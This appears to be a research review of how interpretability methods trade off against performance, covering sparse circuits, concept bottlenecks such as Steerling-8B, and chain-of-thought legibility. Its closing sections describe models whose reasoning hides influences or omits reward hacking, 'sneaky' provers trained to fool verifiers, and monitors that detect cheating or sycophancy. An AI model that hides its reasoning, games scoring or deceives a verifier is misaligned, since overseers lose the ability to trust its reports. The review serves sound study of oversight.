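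In another circuit, the full model used attention to find the name in the sentence, but the pruned circuit attended equally to every token. This still worked because the pruned circuit kept only nodes that responded to names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing. Anyone reading the circuit would miss an important step in the full model's computation.

The most direct evidence came from sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person named. In the examples used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender.

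The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it couldn't have relied mainly on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) describes another way pruning can mislead. Deleting nodes shrinks the activations that enter a normalisation layer, which then amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes with little influence in the full model can therefore have a strong influence in the circuit. In the replication, preventing this amplification made circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model and worse in another.

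Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, which requires that a node outside the circuit could take any value it normally has without affecting the result. They only replaced each of these nodes with its average. They argue that using the average is more likely to make a circuit perform too badly than too well.

The replication mostly set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. Averages may give more faithful circuits, but with them the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The evidence is therefore a serious objection to the pruning method, but not to sparse training itself. It casts more doubt on the 16-fold reduction, which relies on automatic pruning across all the tasks, than on the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the full model's mistakes.

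### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying what each weight does in the full model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero at a time and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

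They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040 nats. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss only 0.00002 above normal, that recovers 95% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.00038 above normal, that recovers the other 5%. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

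They report that 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description. The share depends heavily on how strict the test is. The table covers non-zero weights in the MLP layers, tested on text that the rule-writing model hadn't seen.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
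| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from the replication. The ranking stayed the same with four rule-writing models, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the stricter test.

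This is good evidence that weights in the sparse models have more specific roles. It is weaker evidence about how much explainability reduces performance, because the sparse and dense story models share an architecture but may not have the same loss. Also, single weights in the dense models rarely had a large effect, so their roles are harder to measure.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of the parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if zero weights count as explained. But the zeros do nothing, so this proportion is a poor measure of how well people understand the model. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

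The rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so the method may miss weights with a more abstract role. A weight in the circuit for quotation marks failed with a score of −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token. When they could also refer to the eight tokens before it, the score rose to 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.75.

### Removing weights after training

Training a dense network normally and removing weights afterwards would take much less compute. To test whether this makes an image classifier easier to explain, Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained the network further to recover some of its accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the network's own decisions to a fixed standard. Zhang also limited the amplification by normalisation layers.

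The original network's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,000. After pruning with the main method, this share was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher. The circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. None of the other settings Zhang tried clearly reduced the number of nodes in the circuits.

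To check that the circuits were meaningful, Zhang took a network that had lost 70% of its weights and had not been retrained, then restored the missing weights in one class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the network's predictions for the classes overall. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes reversed at most 42%.

The contrast with the language models suggests that the timing of sparsity matters. Zhang hypothesizes that training with a limit on connections can organize the computation around a few of them, while pruning afterwards removes connections from a computation that is already organized. But the experiments also differ in the type of data and in how many weights were removed, so a fair test would train the same vision network with sparse weights from the start.

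Pruning also lowered accuracy, from 83.7% in the original network to about 62% in the versions with 90% of their weights removed, even after further training.

### Sparse use of experts

A mixture of experts is sparse in a different way, because it skips whole blocks of neurons for each token, while the weights inside each block are usually dense. In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues list two such architectures, MoE-X and Monet, among designs meant to be interpretable without losing much performance. People can trace a token's path through the network by looking at which experts process it.

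That path is only a partial explanation, because it shows which expert ran but not what that expert computed. According to the survey, choosing and coordinating experts can also make training harder and limit what a network can express. These drawbacks apply to modular designs in general and weren't measured in MoE-X or Monet, so they don't show how either compares with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation.

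The two kinds of sparsity can be combined. Gao and colleagues expect that a weight-sparse mixture of experts could hold more non-zero weights in total without mixing their functions, because each token would use only some of those weights. They also think it could run more efficiently.

### Training towards an existing dictionary of features

Another option is to leave the weights dense and make the activations easier to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers normally train it after the model is finished. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing autoencoders to guide the training of a new component.

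They connected an image encoder to a language model through a projector, which turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers that the language model can process like a token. They trained only the projector. Its objective was

L = L(text) + L(SAE)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text about the image. The second is the squared difference between the image patches' activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, averaged over the language model's first five layers. This term is low when features learned from text can describe the patches well.

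Another language model measured explainability by checking whether at least one of the three strongest features in a layer described something in the picture. In the main set-up, at least one did so about three times as often on average with the extra term. The effect on performance depended on the models. The table shows accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, without and with the extra term.

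| Language model | CLIP encoder | DINOv2 encoder | I-JEPA encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 43.0% → 41.0% | 43.5% → 42.1% | 40.5% → 39.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 49.6% → 44.2% | 47.4% → 47.3% | 44.9% → 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.3% → 44.5% | 41.0% → 51.6% | 39.6% → 44.5% |

Every Llama combination gained accuracy on this test, while every Gemma combination lost between a fraction of a point and more than five points. Results on three other tests were more mixed, although Llama improved on most measures. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the extra term helps Llama by keeping the projector from overfitting the training data. Without the term, image patches never resembled text inside Llama, but they did in Gemma's later layers. Since Llama often improved on both performance and explainability, its original projectors were probably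 not on the Pareto front.

The team also intervened on the features, because a label that matches a picture doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. They selected the patches showing an object and added the feature for a different object, such as "dog" in place of "cat". With the DINOv2 encoder and the smaller Gemma model, the description changed as intended, with no invented details, for 59 of 100 images. Without the extra training term, this happened for only 3.

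The language model itself stayed fixed, so the method makes its image inputs easier to interpret but doesn't explain how the model turns them into an answer. Applying the extra term to more layers improved the match between features and pictures only up to a point. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers because that setting kept performance closest to ordinary training among those they tried with DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma model.

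## Making predictions pass through named concepts

A sparse autoencoder finds features that people then have to interpret. With a concept bottleneck, developers first choose a list of concepts that people already understand, such as "sport" or "legal advice", and then train a model whose predictions have to pass through them.

Koh and colleagues proposed this design in 2020 for classifiers. As Madsen and colleagues summarise it, the classifier has two parts:

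c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

The function φ gives each concept a score for the input x, and ψ predicts the answer y from those scores alone. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the answers, with a loss for each. If ψ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum that a reader can check. Suppose a classifier rates film reviews using two concepts, "praises the acting" with a weight of 2 and "complains about the length" with a weight of −1. A review with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the praise outweighs the complaint.

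Performance drops if the answer depends on something missing from the list of concepts. The size of the drop should therefore depend on how complete the list is and whether information outside it can still influence the prediction.

### Eight concepts for car accidents

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, measured how much performance is lost when predictions must pass through a very short list of concepts. The model read written statements about car accidents from a global insurance company and decided whether the insured driver was liable, not liable or partly liable. Insurers must base such decisions on permitted facts, such as whether a driver ran a red light, and not on the driver's nationality.

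An expert defined eight concepts, including "the insured driver is liable" and "the claimant took no defensive action". Two outside firms marked the sentences that expressed them in 2,000 statements. The model then works as follows:

1. BERT, an older language model that encodes text instead of writing it, turns each sentence of a statement into a list of numbers.
2. For each concept, the average of its labelled sentences serves as a prototype.
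3. The concept's score is the similarity between its prototype and the closest sentence in the statement.
4. The model multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The expert chose whether each weight was positive or negative, and training could change only its size.

Kenny and Shah also tested the method on beer reviews, with ten concepts such as a positive or negative comment on taste. The last column of the table shows how often the correct concept responded most strongly to a labelled sentence about an accident.

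| Model | Accuracy, accidents | Accuracy, beer | Correct concept first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 68.7% | 84.2% | – |
| Prototypes learned without labels, sentences encoded separately | 63.3% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| Named concepts, sentences encoded separately | 60.8% | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| Named concepts, sentences encoded in context | 64.5% | 85.1% | 17.3% |

The version that recognised concepts best lost 7.3 points of accuracy on average. Most of this loss came from encoding sentences separately and comparing them with a few prototypes, which lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on accidents and 4.1 on beer. Using named concepts lowered it by roughly another 2.6 points on each. When the sentences were encoded in context, accuracy recovered and on beer slightly exceeded the original, but the model recognised the concepts much less reliably.

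Even 45.9% is better than it looks, because the two firms agreed on only 61.2% of the labels. But some of the concepts are nearly the same as the answer, so a drop in accuracy is more surprising than it would be with more neutral concepts.

Kenny and Shah argue that a model limited to permitted concepts can at best match an unrestricted one. Their argument assumes that the underlying network stays frozen, and they added the concepts to a network already trained for the task. Training everything together might do better, although their preliminary attempts failed.

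They also tested the system with eight claims adjusters, who each classified eight statements. For half the statements, the adjusters saw the system's prediction and the sentence that most influenced it. They averaged 110 seconds per statement with this help and 123 without, but the standard errors were 15 and 30 seconds, so the difference could easily be chance. Five adjusters were faster with help and three were slower. Kenny and Shah report a statistically significant difference between these two groups, but they sorted people by whether they got faster, so the groups were bound to differ.

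Only one adjuster made a mistake, by disagreeing with the system. The study didn't compare the system with the original, more accurate classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations made up for the lost accuracy.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

A model that writes about any subject needs a much longer list. Sun and colleagues (2025), who built concept bottlenecks for large language models, had ChatGPT define concepts for particular collections of reviews and news stories. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for training a general language model. For Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with 8 billion parameters, they built a library in four steps:

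1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages of text, producing about 14 million different tags, such as "fishing techniques".
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. A language model scored how well each group held together, and about 17,000 groups failed.
3. A language model named and described the remaining groups, and near-duplicates were merged.
4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to new passages and labelled the whole training corpus.

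The library has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe subject matter, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI alignment.

Since language models did most of this work, the names could sound sensible without matching anything a person would recognise. To check this, Guide Labs showed nine people the words that were unusually common in the passages for each of 100 concepts. The words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%.

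For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing who had written each name. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names of related but different concepts. This is good evidence for the naming method, though the test covered only one concept in a thousand.

### How a logit splits into concepts

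Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens hidden at random. It generates text by filling in one 64-token block at a time.

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits h, the list of numbers that the last layer produces for a token, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts, and k̂ is the sum of the directions multiplied by their activations. The unknown part, û, works in the same way with 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the model forms during training. The residual, ε, is whatever is left over. (It is separate from the residual stream.)

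Because the output layer is linear, the logit for a token y splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂ · W(y) + û · W(y) + ε · W(y)

where W(y) is the output layer's list of numbers for that token. Suppose the token is "goal", the concept "football" has an activation of 0.8, and its direction would add 2.5 to the logit at full activation. "Football" then contributes 2.0. If other named concepts add 0.3, unnamed ones 1.5 and the residual 0.7, the logit is 4.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any token.

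The sum is exact, but it would be exact for any set of concepts, even random ones, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The three parts therefore add up to the original h when the finished model runs, so the output layer receives everything it would have received without the module. This makes Steerling-8B much less strict than the design of Koh and colleagues, in which the output is computed only from the concepts.

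Training randomly deletes part of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the whole residual in a model with about a billion parameters, so that every prediction had to come from named or unnamed concepts. Performance fell so much that they kept the residual. This is some of their clearest evidence that a stricter bottleneck reduces performance.

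### The purpose of each training term

The training objective adds three terms to the ordinary prediction loss:

L = L(LM) + λ₁ L(concept) + λ₂ L(rec) + λ₃ L(indep)

In the scaling experiments, all three coefficients were 1.

L(LM) trains the model to predict hidden tokens. It is computed from the sum of the three parts, after any deletions from the residual, so it also trains the concept module to support good predictions.

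L(concept) rewards it for recognising the named concepts. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the term uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

where kᵢ is the concept's activation at the i-th hidden token. For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The term is low when this probability is high for labelled concepts and low for the others.

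The reconstruction loss, L(rec), trains the unnamed concepts to capture the part of h that the correctly labelled concepts don't capture, which shrinks the residual.

The independence loss, L(indep), penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts. Without it, the unnamed concepts could repeat information already in the named ones, making it unclear which to credit for a prediction.

During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence terms update only the part of the module that produces the unnamed concepts. Their gradients never reach the transformer layers, so the terms can't directly make those layers predict worse, which probably helps limit the loss in performance. The terms therefore fit the unnamed concepts to whatever the transformer computes, without making the transformer itself simpler.

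### When a concept carries more than its name

A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sport" concept that also encodes gender. Its activation might be 0.8 for passages about men's sport and 0.9 for passages about women's sport. Both values indicate sport, but the model could use the difference to predict "he" or "she", especially by combining small differences across many concepts. The contribution credited to "sport" would still be numerically correct, since removing the concept would change the logit by exactly that amount, but the concept's name would be misleading.

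Leakage happens because the prediction loss rewards useful information wherever the model puts it. Koh and colleagues prevented this by separately training the part that recognises concepts and giving the rest of the model the true labels. Guide Labs replaced the model's own activations for the named concepts with true labels only some of the time. The replacement rate fell from 100% to 50% during pretraining and to zero during a final stage on 150 billion tokens, because a model in use has no labels to rely on. By then, the prediction loss could again push extra information into the named concepts.

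Another remedy is to let the unnamed concepts and the residual carry the extra information. The named concepts are then less likely to encode it, but they also account for less of each prediction.

The independence loss is only a partial safeguard. It can detect gender in the "sport" concept only if the unknown part also encodes gender and the two are linearly correlated. A direct test would check whether a probe can recover gender from the activation of "sport" in passages that are all about sport.

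### Performance at equal compute

To measure the cost of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary models that predict the next token, diffusion models, and versions of both with concepts. They set four compute budgets for each family. At each budget they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total computation stayed about the same. A curve through the results gives the best size and the lowest loss for that budget. They then fitted two power laws across the budgets:

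lowest loss = a · C^α

best size = b · C^β

where C is the amount of compute. The table shows the exponents, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last column is an estimate, from a separate formula, of the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Loss exponent α | Size exponent β | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
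| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a "small, fixed" offset on scaling instead of a penalty that grows with scale. But the offset is a difference in exponents, so the gap in loss changes with compute. With ten times the compute, loss falls by about 13% for the ordinary next-token models and about 15% for the versions with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. If these figures are taken literally, the models with concepts start behind but eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

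Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. Their explanation is that the library is the same size in every model, so it takes up a much larger share of the small ones. At the smallest size, the module adds about 74 million parameters to a 9-million-parameter transformer, or 89% of the total. The small models perform badly for their compute, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The module's share is only 4% in Steerling-8B and would be below 1% in the largest current models. That last figure assumes the library stays the same size, but Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions of concepts.

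The irreducible losses are no better for estimating how much concepts hurt performance. They are about 0.7 nats lower with concepts, but no module can reduce the uncertainty in the text itself. Their intervals are also very wide, especially for diffusion models with concepts.

The most useful number would be the difference in nats between models with and without concepts, trained with the same compute and large enough that the module is a small part of them. The study's main text doesn't report this difference. The exponents are good evidence that the gap doesn't widen quickly within the tested range, but they don't show how big it is.

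That range is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the study's summary, since compute increases only about 50-fold from the smallest budget to the largest. Only Steerling-8B goes further, with roughly 250 times the compute of the largest budget. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted that it would reach 2.61 nats, and it reached 2.72. A plain power law predicted 2.25. The first prediction is fairly close, considering that Steerling-8B also trained on a different mixture of text. This shows that the loss of models with concepts is predictable, but not how much the concepts increase the loss at that size, because the study has no ordinary 8B model trained on the same data.

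An earlier Guide Labs post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), made the stronger claim that interpretability is a "fixed tax", a small constant penalty at equal compute. It reports nearly parallel scaling lines for models with and without concepts, and average test scores that almost overlap. The design had no residual, so it was stricter than Steerling-8B. The small penalty is therefore hard to reconcile with the later finding that removing the residual hurt performance, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

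Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results. Two of the post's three authors are co-founders, and the company has built a product around Steerling-8B. It has released the model, so outsiders can test it, but they would have to train dozens of models to repeat the scaling study.

### Four measures of explainability

The study also tracks four measures of explainability:

- Concept loss is the L(concept) term on new text. It measures how well the model recognises the named concepts.
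- Independence loss is the L(indep) term on new text.
- Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from concepts instead of the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name matches the tokens it promotes most.

All four improved with compute in both families that had concepts. Madsen and colleagues used the small models to predict the values for Steerling-8B, once from total compute alone and once from the number of parameters and training tokens separately.

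| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Independence loss was better than the prediction from compute but far worse than the prediction from the second method, even though the second method fitted the small models more closely. The study's headline result, that independence loss was better than predicted, therefore holds only against the prediction from compute.

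Concept loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage it had not been trained on. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept the same small probability regardless of the text would have a concept loss of about 0.0023. A loss of 0.002, rounded to three decimal places, is therefore weak evidence that Steerling-8B recognises concepts well.

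A concept contribution of 87.6% includes unnamed concepts, so people may not be able to name the reasons for most of a prediction. If named concepts supplied 10% of a logit and unnamed ones 77.6%, the score would be the same. The measure also ignores signs, which can inflate the score. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The score is 6/7, or 86%, yet the concepts cancel out and the logit equals the residual. Reporting the named share separately, with signs, would show much more clearly how much of a prediction the named concepts account for.

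The concept alignment score of 3.77 is fairly good, since 3 on the rating scale means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. It is also encouraging because pretraining doesn't directly reward concepts for promoting tokens that match their names.

The measures also respond differently to how a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training text. Concept loss and independence loss improve mainly with more parameters, alignment improves mainly with more training text, and concept contribution is in between. No single split is best for all four, so kinds of explainability can trade off against each other as well as against performance.

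These measures also did not all keep improving during training. Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's pretraining, which the team attributes to hiding too many tokens while relying less on true labels. Later training brought it down to 1.55, but it rose to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions. Concept contribution and alignment improved slightly during that instruction training.

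Whether explainability improves with scale may also depend on the measure. Ismail and colleagues used a different score for how well models recognise concepts, and it stayed flat as models grew.

### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B scored slightly less, at 48.2% and 49.3%, while the other four scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. The claim that Steerling-8B is within roughly 10% of similar models is based on the average for all six, which was 57.8%. The version of Steerling-8B that follows instructions fell further behind, averaging 33.6% on six tests, about 26% below the 45.4% average of five similar models.

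The other models used much more compute, so they should score higher even if the concepts didn't hurt performance. They also trained on different text, and most of them aren't diffusion models. Guide Labs also found faults in its own training run, such as too little mathematics and code. Any of these could explain part of the gap, so the comparison can't show how much of it is due to the concepts. It does show that a model with a concept module can be useful at this size.

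A more controlled experiment tested steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the model's activations so that it writes about that concept. After pretraining, about a third of the sampled concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly the team added their directions. Evidently, people can't always control a model through its concepts, even when they can account for each logit exactly.

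The team then compared two short training runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in whether they included practice at responding to added concepts. The practice raised a combined score for writing fluently about the chosen concept from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2. The average over five ordinary tests was 52.0% without the practice and 51.9% with it. Making existing concepts easier to control therefore had almost no effect on test performance, but the experiment did not measure the effect of having those concepts in the first place.

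Concepts may help training when predictions don't have to pass through them. The 2025 CoCoMix paper reported that having a model predict concepts made pretraining more efficient. This is compatible with the losses under stricter designs, because learning to predict a concept adds a training signal without removing any other information the model can use. Because the model can still use that other information, the gain doesn't show that the concepts explain what the model writes.

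## Training reasoning text that people can check

Sparse weights and named concepts make the computation inside a network easier to follow. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a different kind of explanation. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can help produce the answer as well as explain it.

Readable reasoning steps may help the model that writes them, whereas readable features inside a network compete with other features for neurons. The main drawback of these steps is the computation needed to generate the extra tokens. Training for readability can also lower accuracy if it steers the text away from whatever helps the model most.

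### Text that does part of the work

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces a token. For longer calculations, it has to write out intermediate results. Suppose a model adds up 40 prices and writes a running total after each one. At the 20th price, it can read the previous total instead of adding up the first 19 again. A reader can check every total, and if the model relies on them, changing one will change the final answer. Text like this tends to be informative because the model uses it to compute the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that reasoning is easier to monitor on tasks that require several steps of computation.

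The argument doesn't cover anything the model can do within its layers. If a question contains a hint that gives away the answer, the model can copy the hint and write a derivation that never mentions it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists several known failures of this kind. Reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, justify a decision the model had already made, or fail to mention that the model exploited a flaw in how a program scores its work. The paper points out that training shapes the text to produce answers that earn a high reward, while a reader later uses it to predict what the model will do. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that text that helps the model earn reward will also help the reader make that prediction.

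Researchers therefore study the legibility of reasoning text, which is how easily a reader can follow and check it, and its monitorability, which is how well a reader can use it to predict the model's behaviour. Both differ from faithfulness. A correct proof lets a reader check an answer even if the model found the answer some other way, and one revealing sentence can alert a monitor even if the rest of the account is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as claims that each need their own evidence.

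### A game between provers and verifiers

In an early attempt to train for legibility, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes a setup in which one model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The verifier stands in for a person who has to check the work of a more capable system. In the main experiments, it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

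A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, training rewards solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it rewards solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
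2. The prover starts again from its original weights and learns to convince this verifier in both roles.

The game is meant to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects any wrong solution a sneaky prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues aimed for only approximate versions of both, since a neural network is unlikely to meet them perfectly.

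To calculate the reward, the program takes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role and subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. If V′ is the result, the reward is

R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives V′ values of 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are 2.5 and −0.5. The other two get −1 even if they are correct, so a fairly convincing wrong solution gets a higher reward than an unconvincing correct one.

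The team deliberately gave convincingness priority in the reward. When they put correctness first instead, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

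### The legibility tax

For comparison, the team trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

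Contractors judged the final solutions of the helpful prover, trained with the prover-verifier game, about as accurately as those of the original model. This prover gained about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. Neither prover Pareto-dominates the other, since the one trained only for correctness is more accurate and the helpful prover is easier to check.

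The human results are good evidence that training for correct answers alone can make reasoning harder to check. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from obscurity rather than length, because long solutions are harder to check within the 45-second limit. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, but this was in a pilot study with design flaws. If this result holds up, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that writes subtler errors.

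Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the gap in accuracy. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and training that text to be legible may have made it less useful for solving the problem. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but its text was more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. All the results come from one fairly easy set of problems with known answers.

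### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee tested this idea. They first trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, only for correct answers, and then froze it. A translator built from the same base model rewrote the solver's solutions. Training rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer and, when that answer was right, for convincing a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. A "sneaky" translator tried to make wrong answers convincing, and was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

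The game allows for a solver that makes mistakes. Kim and Lee prove that in an ideal equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Their experiment covered two rounds of training. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 new grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
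| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the improvement. Kim and Lee note that their single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main reason for its low score. They didn't test legibility with people, but they observed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

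The second model adds computation because the system writes every solution twice. More importantly, the final text doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its answer matches the solver's, which is much weaker than the faithfulness an explanation needs. For a mathematics problem, people may only want a proof they can check. But if a model recommends one job applicant over another, a translator could justify the same choice with reasons that didn't affect the solver's decision.

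### Predicting behaviour from reasoning

To find out why a model did something, people need its original reasoning to be informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor, usually another language model, can use that reasoning to predict properties of a model's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
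- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score, g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores 0 because its TNR is 0. A monitor that flags cases at random, without reading the reasoning, scores at most 0.25, which it reaches by flagging half of them.

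In almost every setting, monitors did much better with access to the model's reasoning than with only its actions and final output. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Results varied between tests, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, a set of ethical judgements that OpenAI used to test whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

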